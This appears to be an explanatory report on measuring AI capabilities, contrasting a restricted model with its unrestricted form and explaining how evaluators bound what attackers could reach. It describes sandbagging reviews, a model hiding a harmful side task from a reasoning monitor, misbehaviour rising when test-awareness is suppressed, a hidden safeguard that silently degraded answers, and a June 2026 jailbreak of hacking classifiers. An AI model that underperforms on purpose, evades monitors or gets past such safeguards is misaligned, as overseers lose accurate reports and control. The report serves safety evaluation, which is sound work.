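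*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests when to start a new attempt instead of extending a run. It compares budgets on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points, because if 11 attempts are equally likely to be the best, the odds are 10 to 1 that the best is in a given group of ten. AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, gained more than this from longer runs at first. But over all the tests combined, every system was gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase by the largest budgets. Once the gain falls below 400 points, new attempts are a better use of tokens, provided someone can pick out the best one.

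### Where more computing didn't help

Vending-Bench is a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Anthropic reports that the test's developer ran Fable 5 at every effort level, and that it did best at "high", with a final balance of $5,680, rather than at either of the two levels above. An evaluator who tested only at "max" would have recorded a lower score. The older Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Fable 5, at $5,787.

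Longer runs can also reduce performance. In *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026), two of three search agents became less accurate when allowed many tool calls, while the third, which was trained differently, stayed stable. The decline therefore seems to depend on training, so someone who could retrain the agent might remove the decline.

A larger budget has no effect if the model doesn't use it. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, at least 92% of failed runs ended because the model kept repeating much the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) recommends reporting utilisation, the share of the permitted calls to the model that a run actually made. If utilisation is 20%, a plateau in performance is weak evidence of what the model could have achieved with the other 80%, and an evaluator should try prompts or software that keep the model working.

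The test software can create a false plateau too. Anthropic stopped using the Terminus-2 harness (or scaffolding) for the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 because it timed out 2.7 times as often as its replacement at the second-highest effort level. A model that reasons for longer is more likely to hit a time limit, so higher effort could lower the score in such a harness even if the model was solving the problems better.

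Researchers disagree about how common real plateaus are. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examines. METR (2026) likewise expects that, on most tasks today, agents' scores will flatten sooner than people's as spending rises. In AISI's hacking tests, however, scores had mostly not flattened at the budgets it tried. AISI suggests that more computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can when it runs code or tests an attack, so hacking tasks may benefit more than most. An evaluator who finds a plateau on medical questions can't assume there will be one on hacking.

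### Compute-equivalent gain

Better tools raise scores on some tests and not on others, and ten points on a mathematics test aren't comparable to ten points on a translation test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed converting these improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It measures how much more computing a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the tool.

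The evaluator takes a model trained with an amount of computing C and measures its score with a tool, then estimates C′, the amount of computing needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, if a model scores 40% alone and 50% with a web browser, and a model without a browser would need five times as much training computing to score 50%, the browser's gain is 5.

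Davidson and colleagues estimated these gains from other researchers' published results. One example was Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute.

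Most of the enhancements in their survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Scaffolding that let a model delegate work to copies of itself and learn from mistakes had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but used about 80 times as much inference compute. Another method generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and used a trained checker to pick one. It had a gain of more than 26, but used about 200 times as much inference compute.

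These figures are from 2023 and describe models that are weak by current standards. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative together. Most gains applied only to particular tasks, and nobody knew how they would combine or change as models grew. Compute-equivalent gain also can't be given a finite value when no amount of training could replace the tool. For example, a model without a browser can't learn this morning's news from last year's documents, however much it trains on them.

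The unit is still useful for thinking about thresholds. If a developer expects that a model with five times the training compute would be dangerous, a tool with a gain of 5 on the relevant tasks could make today's model dangerous for far less money. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level known to be hazardous.

MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 10¹·⁴, or 25, times as much inference compute to make up the difference. This figure is an average over uneven results. Larger models gained more from each extra token on long and difficult tasks, which suggests that inference compute is least able to replace training compute on the tasks that evaluators worry about most.

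### One model in several harnesses

More recent comparisons keep the model fixed and change the harness, the software around it. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three freely available harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, the share of tasks solved differed by at most eight percentage points between harnesses, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. On a fixed budget, a wasteful harness could therefore make a system look much less capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing the harness changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 on a programming test and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking.

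These comparisons all involve harnesses that work reasonably well. Giving a model a tool it lacked can matter more. The next table shows Mythos 5's scores on tests involving images, with and without tools for running Python code and cropping the images. The last column shows how much the earlier Mythos Preview gained from tools on the same tests.

| Test | Mythos 5 without tools | Mythos 5 with tools | Mythos 5's gain | Mythos Preview's gain |
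|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a mechanical part from pictures (BenchCAD, 0 to 1) | 0.379 | 0.650 | 0.271 | 0.254 |
| Answering questions about professional documents (GDP.pdf) | 72.7% | 87.6% | 14.9 points | 15.1 points |
| Reading charts (ChartMuseum) | 85.9% | 93.2% | 7.3 points | 11.5 points |
| Finding items on a screen (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 87.3% | 90.7% | 3.4 points | 13.7 points |
| Answering questions about charts (ChartQAPro) | 71.6% | 72.9% | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |

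The part-drawing task gained the most from tools because it requires a program that draws the part, and with tools the model can run its program, compare the result with the pictures and correct it. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Mythos 5 led Mythos Preview by eight points without tools but trailed it by more than two points with them. A comparison of two models without tools is therefore a poor guide to which would be more useful to an attacker who has tools.

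Anthropic also tested teams of agents. In one arrangement, three, five or ten copies of Mythos 5 worked on a task together and sent each other messages. In another, a lead agent created helpers and kept working alongside them. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, a single agent with a limit of ten million tokens scored 88.0%. The ten-agent team scored 4.2 points higher and finished 2.7 times as fast, and the lead agent with helpers reached 93.3%.

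Teams of agents do better partly because they can use more tokens. On ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program without seeing its source code, a team of five scored 7.9 points more than a single agent. But each agent could use a million tokens, so the team's total limit was five times the single agent's. The BrowseComp comparison is fairer because the ten-agent team, with a million tokens per agent, had the same total limit as the single agent. Even there, Anthropic notes that the team used more tokens to achieve its gains.

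Retesting an older model is the most direct way to see what newer software adds. Anthropic retested Mythos Preview on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer with a mouse and keyboard. The model itself had not changed, but Anthropic had fixed a fault in the zoom tool and raised the number of tokens the model could use in each turn from 16,000 to 128,000. It concluded that it had been underreporting the model's performance, even though it knew the model better than anyone else did.

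### Scaffolding that nobody has invented yet

A curve of score against compute describes one model in one harness. A better harness can raise the whole curve, make it steeper or remove a plateau. For example, without compaction, a model that can take in 200,000 tokens has to stop when its record reaches that length, and its curve is flat from there on. McFadyen and colleagues therefore attribute any weak growth in their results to their test method, and treat the results from their simple harness as a lower bound.

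Past gains are an imperfect guide to what better scaffolding might add. Researchers tend to publish methods that worked, so the average published gain is too high a forecast for the next idea. An attacker, however, can ignore the ideas that fail and use the best one. Gains on older models may also poorly predict gains on newer ones. Mythos Preview gained four times as much from tools on ScreenSpot-Pro as Mythos 5 did, while AISI found that newer models generally benefited more from additional tokens. AISI and Irregular could not say precisely how much of the improvement in long hacking runs came from the models and how much from the scaffolding.

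Reading the failed runs is more informative than extending the curve. *Thinking Before Thinking* describes two runs that both score zero. In one, none of the agent's helpers produces a correct proof. In the other, the agent has a correct proof in memory but submits a flawed revision instead. If a correct answer appeared in 70% of runs and the agent submitted it in 50%, better software for choosing among answers could add at most 20 percentage points.

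That limit covers only better selection. Software that helped the agent produce better answers could add more, depending on why the remaining 30% of runs failed. An engineer could plausibly fix time limits, lost records and missing tools within weeks. If the model had the information, tools and time it needed and still made the same mistake in every run, a new harness is less likely to help, although a helper that catches such mistakes might. Sorting the failures this way lets an evaluator say which part of the score is most likely to rise, but not set an upper bound on it.

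## Released models with a restricted and an unrestricted form

Evaluators usually have to remove a restriction before they can measure what the model can do without it, and they may remove it incompletely or damage the model. With Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, Anthropic already had the unrestricted form and could test it directly.

### The same weights with and without classifiers

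Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners that defend important software. Fable 5, the form for general use, has extra safeguards, mainly against misuse in hacking and biology. According to Anthropic, the hacking safeguard works in two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious conversations to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block them. When a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice.

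Anthropic published hacking scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 but none for Fable 5, because the classifiers consistently fire on these tests. The table therefore uses Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks (Firefox 147) | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |
| Stages reached in attacking the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% | 38 points |
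| Finding a new flaw and using it to write to memory, or better (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 points |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |

Comparing such a pair measures the effect of the classifiers directly. Both forms have the same weights, so the unrestricted one can't have learned anything extra, as a fine-tuned copy might. The effect varies by task, so no single number describes it. The classifiers hold back most of the model's skill at attacking Firefox but very little of its skill on CyberGym, where the older model was already strong.

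A Fable 5 customer's score would depend on how they connect. Software that uses Anthropic's API gets a refusal by default, so an automated test might record a score near zero. In the apps, the user gets Opus 4.8, which has its own default safeguards. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with all safeguards off, so Opus 4.8's 40% may be higher than an app user could score.

The classifiers' delay could instead raise the score. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, and a Fable 5 user would have had the full model until then. Opus 4.8 might do better with that head start than it does alone.

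Mythos 5's scores are lower bounds on what the shared weights can do. AISI, which tested early versions on simulated networks, told Anthropic that higher token limits would probably improve the results. Mythos 5 is also still trained to refuse harmful requests, so lifting the classifiers was not enough to show what it could do in biology. Anthropic therefore used a helpful-only variant for the automated biology tests that tend to provoke refusals.

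Anthropic also tested the model's biology skills by giving six teams 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease with its help. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic takes this to suggest that access to Mythos 5 cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But there were only six teams, and all of them used the model, so the result could also reflect differences between the people.

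Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unguarded biology skills, for example by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are currently prioritizing this. An estimate of what this attacker could do would start from Mythos 5's scores, since Fable 5's are irrelevant here.

### Hidden limits on help with AI development

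The first version of Fable 5 had another restriction, which users could not see. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic announced limits on help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Fable 5 would answer these requests itself rather than hand them to another model, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic said it was worried that Fable 5 could speed up other developers that lacked comparable safeguards.

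Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, objected that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me" is misaligned. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for hacking, and thought the measure looked more like protecting Anthropic's competitive position than safety. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared the measure would hinder benchmarking and AI research in the public interest.

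Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday and reversed the policy late on the Wednesday. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while a hidden safeguard can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

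Hidden degradation would undermine outside testing. Suppose, as an invented example, that an outside group gives Fable 5 a test of 100 AI engineering tasks, and the unrestricted model would solve 70% of them. The hidden safeguard triggers on 40 tasks and cuts the success rate on those to 30%. The model then solves 42 of the other 60 tasks and 12 of the 40, for a score of 54%. The group has no way to know that the unrestricted model would score 16 points higher. If Anthropic later narrowed the safeguard, the score would rise, and the group might report progress in a model whose weights had not changed.

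With a visible fallback, the group could mark the 40 affected tasks and report the others separately. The model's skill at those 40 would still be unknown, but readers would know what was missing. The usual rule for setting refusals aside also fails when degradation is hidden, because the model's answers are still attempts at the task. A tester who follows Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability would therefore count the failures as genuine.

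A tester can look for such a safeguard by running the same tasks on a weaker model from the same developer. If Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on ordinary programming but not on building training systems, the tester would have reason to suspect a restriction, but could not rule out a real weakness without access to Mythos 5. Anthropic ran its own tests of AI research skills on Mythos 5, so the hidden limits would mainly have misled outsiders, including researchers who want to check independently whether AI can speed up its own development.

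### Restriction through training in Opus 4.7 and Opus 5

Anthropic has also tried to limit hacking skills through training. This kind of restriction is harder to measure because no released model had the same training without the restriction.

Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training but gave no figures for the effect. Its later tests of Fable 5's safeguards show that Opus 4.7 could still do a good deal of basic offensive work. For these tests, Anthropic wrote offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware, that models at the level of Opus 4.7 could usually complete. An automated attacker then got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short tasks, even with the model's default safeguards on. The attacker was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, so it may have contributed some of the skill, but that skill had survived the same training.

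Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, is a clearer case of leaving out training, because Anthropic did not train it specifically for hacking. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to general improvement. The next table compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, all without safeguards.

| Result | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets in which the model found a flaw | 80.0% | 79.4% | 61.5% or 38.5% |
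| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score for exploiting the flaw | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Firefox 147: at least partial progress | 90.0% | 87.2% | 68.8% |
| Firefox 147: working attack | 88.4% | 52.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench: runs, out of 410, in which the model could run any code it chose | 132 | 99 | 2 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations completed | 47.0% | 33.7% | 24.4% |

Anthropic's June and July system cards give different figures for Opus 4.8's first score, 61.5% and 38.5%. These add up to exactly 100%, so one card may have reported the share of targets in which the model found nothing. Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 at finding flaws is either about 18 points or more than 41, depending on which figure is correct.

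Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was much worse at exploiting them. Anthropic draws the same contrast from the Firefox results. However, the Firefox test gives the model crashes to start from, and partial progress on it means reaching an early stage of an attack, so it is weaker evidence about finding flaws. The evidence that the two models are almost equal at this comes mainly from OSS-Fuzz.

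AISI judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable of a different kind of hacking, attacking small, weakly defended networks once inside. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network described earlier, in eight of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in six of ten, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder network with some basic defences, Opus 5 got one step further than any earlier model, though it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 on average.

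Leaving out hacking exercises therefore does not guarantee that a model will be poor at hacking. It may have limited Opus 5's skill at writing attacks, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the model's weaker exploitation as deliberate. But the scores do not prove that the omission had this effect, because the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 could come partly from other differences between them. Measuring the effect would require a second version of Opus 5, trained in the same way but with hacking exercises added.

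Anthropic's reported hacking evaluations of Opus 5 involved no further training, so they don't show how quickly fine-tuning would close the gap. Results from other models are a poor guide. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed GPT-3.5's refusals, but training on 264 hacking exercises barely improved gpt-oss, which had already been trained extensively on similar long tasks. Opus 5 may have more room to improve because it had no such specialised training.

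A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of Opus 5 on increasing numbers of solved exploitation exercises and record how many it takes for the Firefox score to approach 88.4%. That number would help show whether the training revealed an existing skill or taught a new one.

ExploitBench results weakly suggest that part of the gap is easy to close. In one version of the test, the software sent a message to keep trying whenever a model stopped early. Opus 5's average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 stages, while Mythos 5 gained only about 0.3 in the June tests. Some of Opus 5's apparent weakness may therefore be a tendency to give up, which an attacker could correct with a line of text.

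### Checking whether the unrestricted form held back

If a model underperforms on purpose, testing it without the classifiers still does not show what it can do. To check for this, Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities. Mythos 5 produced 240 in AI research tests and 500 in hacking tests, and the helpful-only variant produced the other 1,700 in biology tests.

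An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness, and separately for anything else unusual or concerning. A researcher then reviewed the nine transcripts that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

Eight of the nine transcripts came from the helpful-only variant. In six of these, its written reasoning included the possibility of refusing before it went ahead with the task. The other two came from a task on getting DNA orders past safety screening, and the reasoning in both included an intention not to try too hard to evade the screening. Anthropic could not tell whether this made the answers worse. In the ninth transcript, the model decided against a trick that would have unfairly improved its result.

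The review found no sandbagging in the 740 transcripts from Mythos 5 itself. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.4%, but only if the reviewing model would have noticed every case. There is reason to doubt that it would, because the blue team in the auditing game read the transcripts of a password-locked model and saw only ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's review is fairly good evidence against sandbagging by a model that writes down its plan to underperform, but much weaker evidence if the model leaves the plan unwritten. Anthropic describes the review as lightweight and says none of the tests it covered were critical to its decisions about risk.

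The eight helpful-only transcripts suggest that some effects of the refusal training remained in this variant, so its scores could be slightly too low. Anthropic thinks the effect was probably small. The variant generally completed dangerous tasks even when its reasoning raised concerns, and it openly described the limits of its answers. Several of the most important biology tests also used harmless tasks that gave it little reason to hold back. But no measurement supports this judgement, because Anthropic did not directly compare the variant's performance with the final Mythos 5's.

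Another Anthropic experiment shows that a default score can understate what a model can do with better elicitation. Mythos 5 had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that could read its reasoning. It almost never succeeded, mainly because it mentioned the side task in its reasoning. Anthropic then used an automated search to find a better prompt, which raised the success rate to 9.2%. When the monitor could not see the reasoning, the rate was 14.4%. Fine-tuning on successful examples helped less than the better prompt and made the model decline the side task more often, so an evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have set the estimate too low.

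### Three measures of evaluation awareness that barely agree

Anthropic also measured how well Mythos 5 recognised tests. It compared transcripts of real work by its staff in Claude Code, its programming tool, with transcripts from its automated audits, in which another model puts the tested model into various situations and looks for bad behaviour.

The first measure combined the scores of three probes. Anthropic built them from differences in the model's internal activity between paired prompts, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI in a conversation. The second measure used a tool that turns internal activity into text, and counted how often the text mentioned a test. For the third, Anthropic asked the model at the end of each transcript how likely it was that the situation was a test.

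All three measures could distinguish audits from real work and rose when a scenario was more suspicious, but they correlated only weakly with one another. They differed most on audits based on real Claude Code sessions, which the probes scored about the same as real work and the other two measures scored markedly higher. An evaluator with only the probes might have concluded that these audits passed for real use.

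Anthropic's two possible explanations are that the measures capture different kinds of awareness or that some of them are noisy or biased. A weakness of the added question is that it may lead the model to a conclusion it had not reached during the task.

Anthropic then suppressed the directions behind the three probes in 200 audit scenarios, chosen because the model often mentioned being tested in them. Suppressing one direction clearly reduced these remarks and increased misbehaviour, such as accepting claims of authorisation that the model could not verify. Suppressing the other two had smaller and less consistent effects. Help with chemical, biological and other major weapons stayed rare throughout.

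An evaluator could apply this method to capability by repeating a hacking test while suppressing the same directions. A clear rise in the score would suggest that the model had been holding back because it recognised the test. The evaluator could conclude little if the score didn't rise, because the three measures disagree about what the model recognises.

### The bypass of June 2026

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic and outside testers tried to break the safeguards against using it for hacking. Most of them used tasks that weaker models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. Anthropic's automated attacker could make up to 400 attempts to get a response and backtrack whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards.

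A public contest used Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's. About 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks for simple tasks. This is limited evidence that the safeguards would hold, because contestants could not automate their attacks heavily or go back after a block, as a real attacker might. AISI's testers had more success. Within a few hours they could get answers to single questions about hacking, and about two days later they could sometimes get several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get a complete attack in the time available.

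Anthropic released Fable 5 expecting people to find ways past the safeguards, though it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks.

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards.

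The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only that the model had identified minor, already known flaws. In its fuller account at the end of June, it also mentioned the exploit code.

Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. The fallback already let Fable 5 users get Opus 4.8's help with some blocked requests, so by Anthropic's account the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

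The incident therefore has to be compared with two separate estimates. The first was of how well the safeguards would hold. Anthropic had predicted narrow failures and reports that this one was narrow. AISI's jailbreak, which Anthropic had disclosed at the release, seems to have gone at least as far. The second estimate, represented by Mythos 5's scores, was of what the model could do if the safeguards failed completely. The incident barely tested this estimate, because its tasks were so easy that success did not show whether Fable 5's extra skill had been unlocked.

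A better test would apply the bypass to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 usually can't, such as the Firefox attacks. A success rate that stayed near 8.8% would mean the bypass had exposed little of the gap, while one near 88.4% would mean it had exposed nearly all of it. Anthropic's account of its testing covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic concludes that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, which is true of those tasks, but the technique might have exposed some on harder ones. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the answer. It says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

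The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't measure how often the classifier would block a new one.

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale combines how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

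Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but one that did so today would get the lowest rating because every security scanner already detects it. By the same standard, the June bypass would probably rate at or near the bottom, if Anthropic's account of it is right.

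The scale suits decisions about how urgently to fix a jailbreak. It is less suited to measuring what a restricted system could do, because a technique demonstrated only on easy tasks may get a low rating before anyone tries it on hard ones. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise the calculated rating but not lower it.

### How later releases changed the gap

The difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depends on which model answers Fable 5's blocked requests, so it can change while the weights stay the same. By the time Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifiers, restricted requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology were going to Opus 5. Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and sometimes slightly better. But Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in biology, so the automated tests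 probably miss part of the gap. A comparison based on those tests alone would suggest that the restriction now withholds almost no biology capability.

The limits on hacking have changed too. Any user can have Opus 5 search source code for flaws, but its classifiers still block searches of compiled programs, whose source code attackers often lack. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, so blocking Fable 5 from searching source code no longer keeps much of that ability from the public. Blocking Fable 5 from writing attacks still keeps attack-writing ability from the public, because Opus 5 is weaker at this and is also blocked from doing it.

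Developers can also restrict who may use a model instead of what it does. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Under that arrangement, outsiders have no restricted form to test and depend on what the developer and its partners publish.

The June scores are for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the gap between them may differ in newer versions such as Fable 5.2. A developer needs to retest the restricted and unrestricted forms whenever it changes the weights, the classifiers or the fallback model. It should test the restricted form as customers receive it, because tests of a stand-in such as Opus 4.8 would leave out the work the full model does before a block and the runs the classifiers never flag.

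## How evaluators turn measurements into a stated bound

A developer deciding how to release a restricted model has to combine these measurements into one claim: if this restriction fails, this attacker with this budget could get at most this far. No score proves such a claim, because a score is only a lower bound. Evaluators have to argue for the upper bound in steps:

1. Name the failure, such as a bypassed classifier or stolen weights.
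2. Name the attacker, including their access, skill, money and time.
3. Try to elicit the capability with at least the same access, skill, money and time.
4. Take the best result from any method.
5. Add a safety margin.
6. Set a date or an event that triggers a new test.

Which failure evaluators should assume depends on the decision the bound will inform. An example protocol by METR (2024), for testing whether AI systems could do serious harm on their own, allows separate thresholds for keeping a model's weights, using the model internally, releasing it and building a more capable version. A developer that never releases a model doesn't need a bound for bypassed classifiers, but it still needs one for stolen weights. Assuming a complete bypass is more cautious, because an actual bypass may work only on a few easy tasks, as the one behind the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 apparently did.

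For the third step, Redwood Research suggests comparing labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each member is probably more skilled. The contractors can also read about any new method the terrorists could. Their best result is therefore a reasonable limit on what lone terrorists could achieve with the model, though not on what a state agency could.

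Evaluators also have to decide whether a helpful-only model is enough. Redwood Research argues that training a model to be helpful removes a tendency to underperform if that tendency also appears during the training. Refusal probably does appear, because it affects many kinds of request. A model that sandbags only on a few important tests might never do so during helpful-only training, so evaluators would have to fine-tune it on the dangerous task itself. Even then, if evaluators randomly split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the training set leaves out that task.

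### Which failures count

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators first improve the system on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. At a minimum, they fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and work through long tasks, and they test whichever version scores highest. The score also depends on what they do with failed runs.

Besides the "spurious" failures (such as refusals) and "real" ones described earlier, METR has a third category, tradeoffs, where a fix would help on some tasks and hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but one that checks less may make more mistakes on other tasks. Evaluators must correct every spurious failure in the test, either by fixing it and running the task again or by counting the run as a success. They don't correct real failures if they tried to fix that kind during practice. They may treat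 tradeoffs as either spurious or real.

These choices can change the result a lot. Suppose a system fails 60 of 100 tasks. It refuses 15, runs out of tokens on 10 because it is too careful, and makes real mistakes on 35. The plain score is 40%. Counting the refusals as successes raises it to 55%, and also counting the 10 tasks where it ran out of tokens raises it to 65%. The system would probably have failed some of those 25 tasks anyway, so 65% is likely too high, but for an upper bound it is safer to err high than low.

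METR wants an explanation for every failed run, so that an outsider can use the transcripts to check how evaluators sorted the failures. It lists warning signs such as failures on easy tasks, or a total that falls after evaluators exclude or repeat some runs. It also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model, where the right answer is known. Finally, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tests the first claim by trying to beat the score.

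Chance also makes scores uncertain, so a score of 50% on 200 independent tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about seven percentage points either side. If the interval includes the developer's threshold, evaluators following METR's protocol can either treat the model as above the threshold or repeat the tests until the interval lies below it, with a correction for having stopped when the result was favourable. Repeating the same tasks only reduces random variation between runs. If the 200 tasks happen to be unusually hard for this model, the evaluators need new ones.

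### Arguing for a margin from past gains

Evaluators usually justify a particular margin by arguing that similar systems improved by about that much after testing. METR measured such improvements with GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks. OpenAI's further training raised the success rate from 5% for the base model to 30%. METR's better prompts, tools and selection of actions then raised it to 38%.

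The first gain shows that no modest margin can make up for testing a badly prepared model. The second is closer to what evaluators need, but it wasn't statistically significant. Each score had an uncertainty of about six points, so if they are treated as independent, the true gain could be anything from zero to about 16 points. An evaluator who used eight points as a margin would ignore the upper half of that range. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, and it thinks someone with the weights might have gained substantially more. These models are old, and AISI found that newer ones make much better use of large token budgets.

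An evaluator with several past gains can use the largest as the margin. If the next gain is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, the chance that it exceeds all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). With three past gains, there is a 25% chance that the margin is too small, and lowering that to 5% would take 19 past gains. Few developers have 19 comparable models, and the assumption that every rank is equally likely fails if gains are growing from one generation to the next.

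Percentage points are also an awkward unit, since ten points mean something different at 50% than at 90%. METR's protocol groups tasks into levels, where level 0 tasks take a person one to four minutes and each later level takes four times as long. Adding up the average success rates at all levels gives a total L, which converts to a time horizon in hours:

H = 4ᴸ / 60

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels has L = 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Adding a margin of half a level doubles any model's horizon, in this case to 3.4 hours. METR had not shown by experiment that scores on this scale rise smoothly as models improve. In 2024 it would defend only one very cautious threshold, a horizon of one hour, below which it thought a substantial risk of catastrophe was unlikely. Leading models now have horizons well above one hour.

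*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* proposes forecasting later improvements as compute-equivalent gains, though its authors admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

### One model and two failures

The invented system from the start of this account scored 50% on hacking exercises with tools and no refusals, and 60% when it was also fine-tuned. Suppose it also has a classifier that blocks hacking requests. The developer has decided that the system would need much stronger precautions if a criminal group with ten engineers and $200,000 could use it to score 65%. The evaluators had at least as many engineers and as much money as that group. The developer also retested three earlier models six months after their release, so it has some data on how much scores rise in that time.

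| Step | Classifier and refusals bypassed | Weights stolen |
|---|---|---|
| What the group can change | Prompts, tools and number of attempts | All of these and the weights |
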